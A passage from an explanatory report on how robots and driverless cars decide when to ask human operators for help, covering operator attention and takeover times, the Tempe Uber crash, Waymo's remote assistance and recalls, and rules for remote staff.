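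Adding robots may also bring little benefit if people have to correct all of them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots that learned from human corrections stopped improving on two difficult tasks as the fleet grew, and got worse on a third. Limited human attention is one possible reason, though the data also changed. When the robots learned from their own successful attempts instead, 96 of them raised the success rate for packing phones from 79% to 98%. People still had to reset the scenes and mark each attempt as a success or failure.

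### How a queue changes the decision to ask

Most of the planners described so far give a request a fixed cost, but in a fleet the cost depends on how many robots are already waiting. In the earlier ask-or-act example, a failure cost $50, asking cost $2 and the person erred 1% of the time, so the robot should ask if its chance of failure was above 5%. Suppose asking costs $2 when the operator is available immediately, plus 50 cents for each minute of waiting. If each answer takes a minute, every request ahead in the queue raises the threshold by one percentage point. With nine requests ahead, the robot should ask only if its chance of failure is above 14%.

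A request also delays the robots that ask later. In the queue with steady arrivals, one extra request adds an average total of ρ / (1 − ρ)² minutes to the other robots' waits. With 20 robots, the added waiting comes to 6 minutes, which costs $3. Adding the robot's own average wait of 2 minutes brings the cost of asking to $6 and the threshold to 13%.

With 27 robots, the extra delay is 90 minutes, which costs $45 and brings the full cost of asking to $51.50. That is more than the cost of a failure, so another request does more harm than good at that level of demand. If the robots respond by asking less often, the queue shortens and the cost of asking falls again. The planner therefore has to keep updating this cost, which works much like Dahiya and colleagues' charge for operator time. Jiang and colleagues, whose exploring robot learned when to alert its operator, leave competition between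 several robots to future work.

The queue can affect a robot's route. In the earlier driving example, the car should take the direct route if manual control has a penalty of 6. If a queue raised that penalty to 10, the car should take the longer, unsupervised route instead.

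## Can people supervise and take over as the planners assume?

An operator with no queue can still miss what a robot is doing or approve a request without reading it. Most of the planners described so far rely on some version of these four assumptions about the operator:

- The operator responds to the same situation in the same way each time, apart from some random error.
- The operator pays attention while supervising. Basich and colleagues assume a driver "ready and capable of taking control".
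- The operator has enough time to act. The competence-aware model includes the chance of an override but not the seconds it takes.
- The operator understands what the robot can and can't do.

A learning robot can tolerate some inconsistency from its supervisor, although real overrides may be hard to predict. Basich and colleagues studied two safety drivers and found that no feature in the car's model had a correlation with their overrides stronger than 0.55. Lapses of attention and slow reactions are more dangerous because they can remove the protection the supervisor is meant to provide.

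### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make its operator's job harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where machines did the routine work and people took over when something went wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate.

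These tasks include the hardest parts of the job, and the operator gets little practice at them. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has only watched the machine for months may perform like a beginner when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than during normal running.

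The operator may also have lost track of the process. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over immediately must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Checking a computer's decisions is also difficult if the computer is used because it decides faster and better than a person. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

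*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on existing research and doesn't measure how large these effects are in robots or cars. Later experiments tested parts of the argument.

### Losing track of what the machine is doing

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people lose this awareness when a machine makes the decisions. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and examined what happened when the program failed.

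People with low situation awareness made decisions more slowly after the program failed. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from actively working through the problem to passively receiving information. This is a problem for supervised operation, because the operator mostly watches.

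Giving operators more to do might keep them mentally involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels between manual and automatic control partly for this reason. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had tested the idea systematically, with mixed results. Designers therefore can't assume that asking operators for approval will keep them engaged.

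Operators can also be wrong about which mode the machine is in. With this mode confusion, an action that would be right in the mode they assume has a different effect in the actual one. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, give a possible example from 1992, when an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, that angle would produce a descent of less than 900 feet per minute.

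A robot that changes its level of autonomy from one action to the next creates more opportunities for such mistakes. Suppose a driver thinks the car is waiting for permission to pass a parked truck, when it has already started to pass under supervision. The driver may not be watching for oncoming traffic. Penalizing changes of level makes them less frequent but doesn't make them easier to notice.

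### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times, which had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so takeover time depends partly on how urgent drivers think the situation is.

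Comparisons within the same studies show what else makes a difference:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover in an experiment, compared with the first | −1.00 seconds |
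| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and warning sounds are less certain because each comes from five or fewer studies.

A driver can act before understanding the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, distinguish physical readiness to drive from the first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, perhaps because it is mostly a reflex, but the time to a conscious input varies more. In one experiment in their review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to make a conscious input in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

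Drivers may deliberately turn the wheel before they understand the scene. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had seven seconds' warning took over after 2.89 seconds on average, but their situation awareness was still low. A planner that counts the transfer as complete at the first input will overestimate how safe the next few seconds are.

Faster takeovers can also be worse. Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with stronger acceleration forces and more variation in the car's lane position. Urgency probably explains part of this. Karimi (2025) notes that in most studies, drivers with less time take over sooner but less well.

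Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, as Martens and Zhang point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020). In another experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 12 would take more than seven seconds. Some drivers may have felt no need to hurry because the situation wasn't urgent.

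Only five of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with average takeover times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These drivers were probably trained to supervise test vehicles, so their times may not predict well how fast a commuter would react after watching films for half an hour.

### The death in Tempe

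On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's procedures required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, keep their hands and foot hovering over the controls, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

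| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, but the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to "other", and the software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
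| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds as the software starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also delayed emergency braking by one second so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies in the meantime. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit when the delay ended, it slowed only gradually, even though braking harder would have reduced the force of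 the impact.

Phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of a bend. That is slightly less than the 2.14-second average that Zhang and colleagues found for cars whose drivers are meant to watch the road. An attentive operator might therefore not have stopped in time, but even some braking would have given the pedestrian more time to get clear.

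An earlier alert might also have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the car sounded an alert that its automated system was disengaging. If the car had sounded an alert at the first detection, an equally quick response would have left 2.6 seconds before the crash. An alert when the software predicted the collision would have been too late.

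The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough, typically because it rarely goes wrong. It listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as other contributing factors.

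Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Research that the NTSB reviewed shows that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving a robot can make the person supervising it less effective. Choosing to watch a show isn't quite the same as letting attention drift, but the NTSB treated the long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras filmed operators, but the operators' supervisors rarely checked the video.

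A competence-aware car could overestimate its competence if its operator is inattentive, because it records silence during supervised operation as a lack of objection. Suppose an operator would override 20% of the car's turns if they were always watching, but looks away a third of the time. If the lapses are unrelated to which turns the operator would override, the car records overrides on only about 13% of turns. That is below the 15% limit in Basich and colleagues' navigation simulation, so the car could be allowed to turn unsupervised.

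### Approving without thinking

Asking for approval avoids some of these problems, but the answer is useful only if the operator has thought about the request.

Let r be the share of requests that the operator considers properly, and suppose the operator automatically approves the rest. After a careless yes, the robot is as likely to fail as if it had acted alone, but it has also paid the cost of asking. The ask-or-act threshold then becomes

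p > e + c/(r × F)

With the earlier figures ($50 for a failure, $2 for asking and a 1% error rate), the robot should ask for help if its chance of failure is above 5% when the operator considers every request, 9% when they consider half, and 41% when they consider one in ten. This assumes that a careless answer costs as much as a careful one. The robot also can't easily estimate r, the share of requests the operator considers, because a careless yes looks the same as a careful one.

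Requiring people to respond doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. Bainbridge discusses plants that made operators log readings so that they would watch the instruments. Logging takes more thought than tapping "approve", but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even a conscientious operator may lack the information to judge a robot's request, because someone who has been working on something else sees the proposal but not what led up to it. Bainbridge argues that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if these are less efficient. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath (1980) in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

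Too many requests can lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop taking warnings seriously. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm and not respond. Robot operators could easily start ignoring requests too if most are unnecessary, as they were with the simple threshold that Karli and colleagues tested.

These findings make careless approval plausible, but they don't show how often people approve a robot's bad plans. Designers could measure this by occasionally inserting a request that the operator ought to refuse, and blocking the action if the operator approves it. They would need to do this sparingly, since Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them distrust it.

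### What could make supervision safer?

Monitoring the operator is an obvious response to the Tempe crash. Uber later put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time, which the NTSB said began to address the problem. After an earlier fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to develop better ways to detect when drivers using SAE Level 2 features weren't engaged, and to alert them. A camera can probably detect someone who keeps looking at a phone, but it is less useful when the person is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

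A planner could consider whether the operator has attention to spare when deciding who should be in control. Basich and colleagues describe a system by Petousakis and colleagues that does this by estimating the operator's cognitive availability from live video. This could prevent the robot from handing control to someone who is distracted. But if the operator is unavailable and the robot can't cope either, the robot needs a safe way to stop.

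Earlier warnings give people more time to understand the situation. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend giving 5 to 15 seconds of warning. In one of them, drivers who had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds took over after an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively, so they had most of the additional time to assess the situation after taking control. Liang and colleagues favour adapting the warning time to the driver and the situation, because warnings that come too early can seem like false alarms.

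However, a car can give early warning only of problems it can predict. At 120 km/h, it travels 500 metres in 15 seconds. Its map may show that its permitted area ends in 500 metres, but it can't give the same notice of a pedestrian who steps into the road. In Tempe, the car detected an object in good time but didn't recognise the danger. Alerting the operator to every object with an uncertain classification might have helped that night, but it would probably also have produced many false alarms.

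Training can restore some of the practice that automation takes away. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control every shift or, where that isn't practical, time in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues found that second takeovers were one second faster than first takeovers, which suggests that even a little practice helps, although participants may also have been expecting the second request. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies. Training also doesn't ensure attention. The operator in Tempe had completed a three-week course, and the NTSB found that neither experience nor knowledge of the system was a factor.

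Designers shouldn't rely on supervision when nobody can react in time. Bainbridge argues that failures which develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Volvo had fitted the test car in Tempe with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on. Automatic braking can still respond to false alarms, a problem Uber had tried to solve by delaying it.

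Designers of a competence-aware planner could apply Bainbridge's advice by setting its autonomy profile to permit supervised operation only where nearly all operators, not just the average one, would have time to understand a problem and correct it. This would rule out some situations in which planners currently depend on supervision, such as passing a parked truck, where an oncoming vehicle might leave the driver just two seconds to act. A car should therefore start that manoeuvre only if it can finish or abandon it safely without help.

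## What do driverless cars do when they need help?

A driverless taxi has to keep itself safe until help comes. The help is usually remote assistance, in which a person in an operations centre answers a question or gives advice while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. Interiano (2026) makes the same distinction in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* for Aurora's driverless trucks, which act on advice only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

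Interiano was replying to US Senator Edward Markey, who in February 2026 questioned seven companies about their remote staff. The replies contain a lot of detail that the companies had not published before. But the companies were describing their own systems, so the records of federal investigators and regulators are a useful check.

### One request at Waymo

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and Waymo's letter to Markey explain what happens when, for example, a car comes to a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones:

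1. The car sends a request because the situation is ambiguous. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request. Agents don't watch particular cars, but wait in a common pool.
3. The agent sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the pictures to see what led up to the request.
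4. The agent answers the question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect and either follows it, delays or refuses. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Some requests are much simpler, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean. If a car has stopped and advice isn't enough to get it moving, Waymo sends someone to drive it away.

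The car stays in control while it waits for help and continues to work on the problem. It keeps driving or remains where it is, depending on which seems safer. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. It describes the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds", but gives no exact figure and doesn't say how long the slowest answers take. If the car loses its connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over.

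Remote agents are not meant to prevent collisions, which can happen faster than anyone could respond. A Waymo car in Santa Monica braked on its own before it hit a student, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

This arrangement doesn't quite match any of the four levels of autonomy. It resembles approval-gated action, but the car can go ahead without an answer if the situation becomes clear. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that a car could be said to drop to SAE Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. The comparison is imperfect because a Level 2 driver watches the road and can brake at any moment, and a Waymo agent does neither. But Koopman is right that someone can influence the driving without touching a pedal, as a case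 in Austin later showed.

### Remote driving and monitors in the car

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, does allow remote driving. In its March 2026 letter, the company calls this a last resort for moving a car stuck in a bad position without waiting for a police officer or Tesla employee to reach it. Remote staff can take control only if the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. They can also change its path or move it a short distance forwards or backwards.

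The speed limit matters because the operator sees the road slightly late and the car receives each command late. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres before it starts to respond, on top of the distance it covers while the operator reacts. At 2 mph, the delay adds only about 27 centimetres.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move from a fast road onto the shoulder, at 2 mph and with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, agents had used the tool only in training. It is fairly similar to Tesla's nudge, so the two companies differ less than their terminology suggests, although only Tesla lets staff drive at up to 10 mph.

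Most of Tesla's robotaxis still had a safety driver in the front passenger seat in spring 2026, according to techyes (2026). This form of supervised operation depends on the safety driver's attention, as the arrangement in Tempe did.

Zoox's remote staff, like Waymo's, only advise the car. They can see what it detects and its planned movements, and can suggest a path, but the car decides whether and how to follow it. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. Waymo's letter also contrasts its approach with that of Chinese companies, but Waymo competes with them, and neither source shows how often or how fast the Chinese companies' staff drive the cars.

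*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, combines the letters with answers to follow-up questions. The table shows the situation in early 2026. The delays measure the time it takes to send information one way and don't include the time a person takes to think.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
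| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposals or suggest others | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's proposals or suggest other paths | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
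| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |

May Mobility and Motional come closest to requiring human approval before a car acts. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops, sends its plan to an agent and waits for approval or an alternative. Even after approval, the car won't proceed if it detects something in the way.

Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a safety risk and criticises Waymo for employing people in the Philippines, where the delay is longer. This concern is well founded for remote driving, for which the office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, but it is less convincing for remote assistance. If an agent needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer, another tenth of a second makes little difference, particularly when the car has stopped. The office acknowledges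 that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

A stronger objection is that remote agents may not know the road rules where the cars drive. Waymo's agents in the Philippines must have a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one, though Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. Only agents in the United States handle collisions and other complex emergencies.

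### How many cars does one assistant cover?

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to disclose how many remote staff it has on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the number as about 70 worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, but the actual workload differs because some cars are parked or charging and the 70 include the team that deals with collisions and the police. The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, so the ratio may have changed.

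These figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars could have been getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were making over 400,000 trips a week, so even if the agents never paused, they could have spent no more than about 106 seconds on each trip, or 11 seconds on each mile. The real figure must be well below this, because agents who were always busy couldn't answer within seconds. The cars therefore drive themselves most of the time, but the calculation doesn't show whether they need help on every trip or only on every fiftieth.

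All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help. Waymo argues that a count of requests would be a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because most requests resolve themselves. This is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would largely avoid the problem, but Waymo withheld it too, as confidential business information.

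Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 about 6% did, after the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. The reasons for asking for help have changed, but these percentages don't show that the cars ask less often.

Waymo measures how often its agents are correct and how long they take, and it immediately suspends an agent's certification after a mistake. But it hasn't published the agents' error rate, their response time or how often its cars request help. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate when a car should ask for help rather than act alone, or check whether Waymo's cars ask at the right times.

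### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service in the city until the next day.

In a blog post a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to make the congestion worse.

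An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 300 cars each reach a dark junction after every minute of driving and always ask for confirmation, and 35 agents each take 20 seconds to answer a request. The agents can give 105 answers a minute, so each car crosses a junction only once every 2.9 minutes on average and spends nearly two of those minutes waiting. If the cars asked at only one junction in ten, they would send at most 30 requests a minute, and the agents would be free most of the time.

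Waymo's main remedy was also to have its cars request confirmation less often. It said it had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and that it would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also planned to improve its emergency procedures.

This change is sensible because the confirmations had become much more disruptive than their designers expected. A check that delays one car for a few seconds on an ordinary day can block a street when hundreds of cars need it. But the change only addresses power cuts, and a flood or an earthquake could produce a similar surge of different questions. A more general solution would be to raise the penalty for asking as the queue grows, as described earlier for fleets.

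Companies can also limit the number of cars that might need help. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Waymo can also move work between its centres and call in more agents. Transferring work helps when one centre fails, but does little if every centre is busy with the same emergency.

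### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. Texas officials found that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

The first explanation was a software fault. Waymo's cars are programmed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and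 no collisions.

Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, this time after a remote agent's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

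The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it had not yet determined the probable cause. They show that the agent gave a wrong answer and that the car then moved, but not why the agent made the mistake. The agent may have taken the vehicles driving past as a sign that the bus had finished loading, or the signals may have been hard to see in the pictures.

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence was to blame. A slow connection is unlikely to be the cause, because the stop arms were out before the car sent its request and still out when it left, so pictures delayed by a fraction of a second would also have shown them out. Also, the agent was in Michigan rather than the Philippines.

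The office's other question, why the car followed bad advice, is more important. All the companies say their cars reject unsafe suggestions. A car can do this when its sensors contradict the suggestion, as they did with the cyclist. But this car asked because it was unsure whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The road ahead may also have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The ability to refuse advice therefore protects against some mistakes, but much less against wrong answers to questions the car can't resolve itself.

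The car was also in a safe position before it asked. Waiting for the bus to leave would probably have taken a minute or two, while driving past could have endangered a child. Because a wrong "go" could do much more harm than a wrong "stay", Waymo could require stronger evidence for "go", for example by having two agents agree before a car passes a school bus. If each agent independently made mistakes 1% of the time, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. The benefit would be smaller in practice, since two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake.

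The problem continued after January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 25 March while children were loading.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

In April and May 2026, well before California intervened, Waymo's cars drove onto closed freeway ramps and into lanes closed for construction. In mid-2026, the company recalled all 3,871 cars that used its fifth-generation system, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car might enter a construction zone at speed because it fails to recognise the zone or gives too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

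The incidents started again in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars are involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a coned-off construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
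| 11 November | The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways |
| 17 November | The DMV announces the bar, and Waymo confirms that it has paused freeway driving in other states too |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents. The DMV still found an "imminent hazard to public safety", because the cars kept entering areas where people were working. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo's own pause also affects Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it had offered freeway trips.

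In the terms of a competence-aware planner, the regulator changed the autonomy profile by removing unsupervised operation on freeways while still allowing it on city streets. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. That suggests the company may still be able to test on freeways under supervision, with a person at the wheel. Waymo has to satisfy the DMV, whereas the simulated cars earned new levels of autonomy through their operator's approval.

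Barring the cars from all freeways because of 11 incidents is much easier to enforce than a narrower limit, because a car can reliably tell from its map whether a road is a freeway. A limit such as "no unsupervised driving in construction zones" works only if the car can recognise a construction zone, which it had failed to do. Waymo's update of 6 November was a narrower measure of this kind, and three cars entered a closed area three days later. The drawback of the broader limit is that passengers have slower trips, even on days when no lanes are closed, although most freeway trips never come near a closed lane.

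Remote assistance offers little protection here, because nothing prompts a car to ask about a closure it doesn't recognise. Even a car that does ask would cover about 145 metres at 65 mph in the five seconds that a fairly quick answer might take, so it would need to ask early or slow down first.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls of 19 November covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no lasting remedy by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other concerns junctions where a police officer or city worker directs traffic by hand, because the cars did not always stay stopped when told to. Waymo had corrected this with a software update before it filed the recall.

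The second fault also matters during power cuts. Police often direct traffic by hand when the lights fail, so a car that crosses dark junctions more decisively also needs to understand an officer's signals. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such situations are hard for robotaxis because driving is partly social, and people improvise rules and expect others to follow them. On Interstate 280, for example, human drivers knew to stay behind the zigzagging patrol cars without needing a rule about it.

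### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. In March 2026, Markey's office announced plans for a bill on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is allowed and what companies must report.

California goes further. It already required training for remote staff, as Zoox notes in its letter. The DMV also reviews remote assistants based in the state and adds them to the company's permits, according to Nuro's letter. In April 2026, the state updated its rules, adding further standards for remote operations staff, according to Sierra Daily News.

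The new rules also cover emergencies. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other first responders within 30 seconds. Officials can send an electronic order for a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such an order temporarily changes the autonomy profile and doesn't depend on the car recognising the emergency.

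A shooting in Austin, Texas, showed why response times matter. A Waymo car was in the way at the scene, and a police officer had to get in and drive it off, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A company that answers the phone within 30 seconds may still be unable to move its car that quickly if its staff can only give advice. Remote driving could help in such cases, but it would bring back the problems of delay and limited awareness that advice-only systems avoid.

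Elsewhere, companies rely largely on voluntary guidance. An industry group linked to SAE published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023, which Aurora says it follows. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against the same guidance in 2025. The auditors spent several days at an operations centre, examined training and daily work, and confirmed that the agents were assisting rather than driving. Such an audit can establish that a company follows sound procedures, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working under a programme that had recently passed one. Regulators could learn more by requiring companies to report how often agents answer wrongly and what the cars do next.

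## How has changing autonomy worked in assembly, disaster sites and space?

A Waymo car can usually reach a trained agent within seconds. Robots that build, search or explore may share one busy operator or wait most of an hour for a reply, and it may be impossible to repair what they break.

### Three robots build a frame

Simmons, Singh and colleagues proposed teams of robots for construction in orbit, on the Moon and on Mars, where human labour is scarce and expensive, in *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*. Their group at Carnegie Mellon University hoped that a few people on Earth could eventually oversee many such teams. They called their approach sliding autonomy, another name for adjustable autonomy.

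*Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) tested sliding autonomy with three robots that built a square frame from four beams and four connectors. The connectors stood on casters and rolled away when pushed, which roughly imitated conditions in space. A robotic crane held each connector still while a wheeled robot with an arm pushed a beam into it. Neither had cameras, so the third robot, called the Roving Eye, used its own to locate everything and sent them the positions.

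The researchers compared four modes:

- **Full autonomy.** The robots worked with no help.
- **System-initiative.** The robots could call the operator, who otherwise could not intervene. Between calls, the operator did an unrelated task with the screen off.
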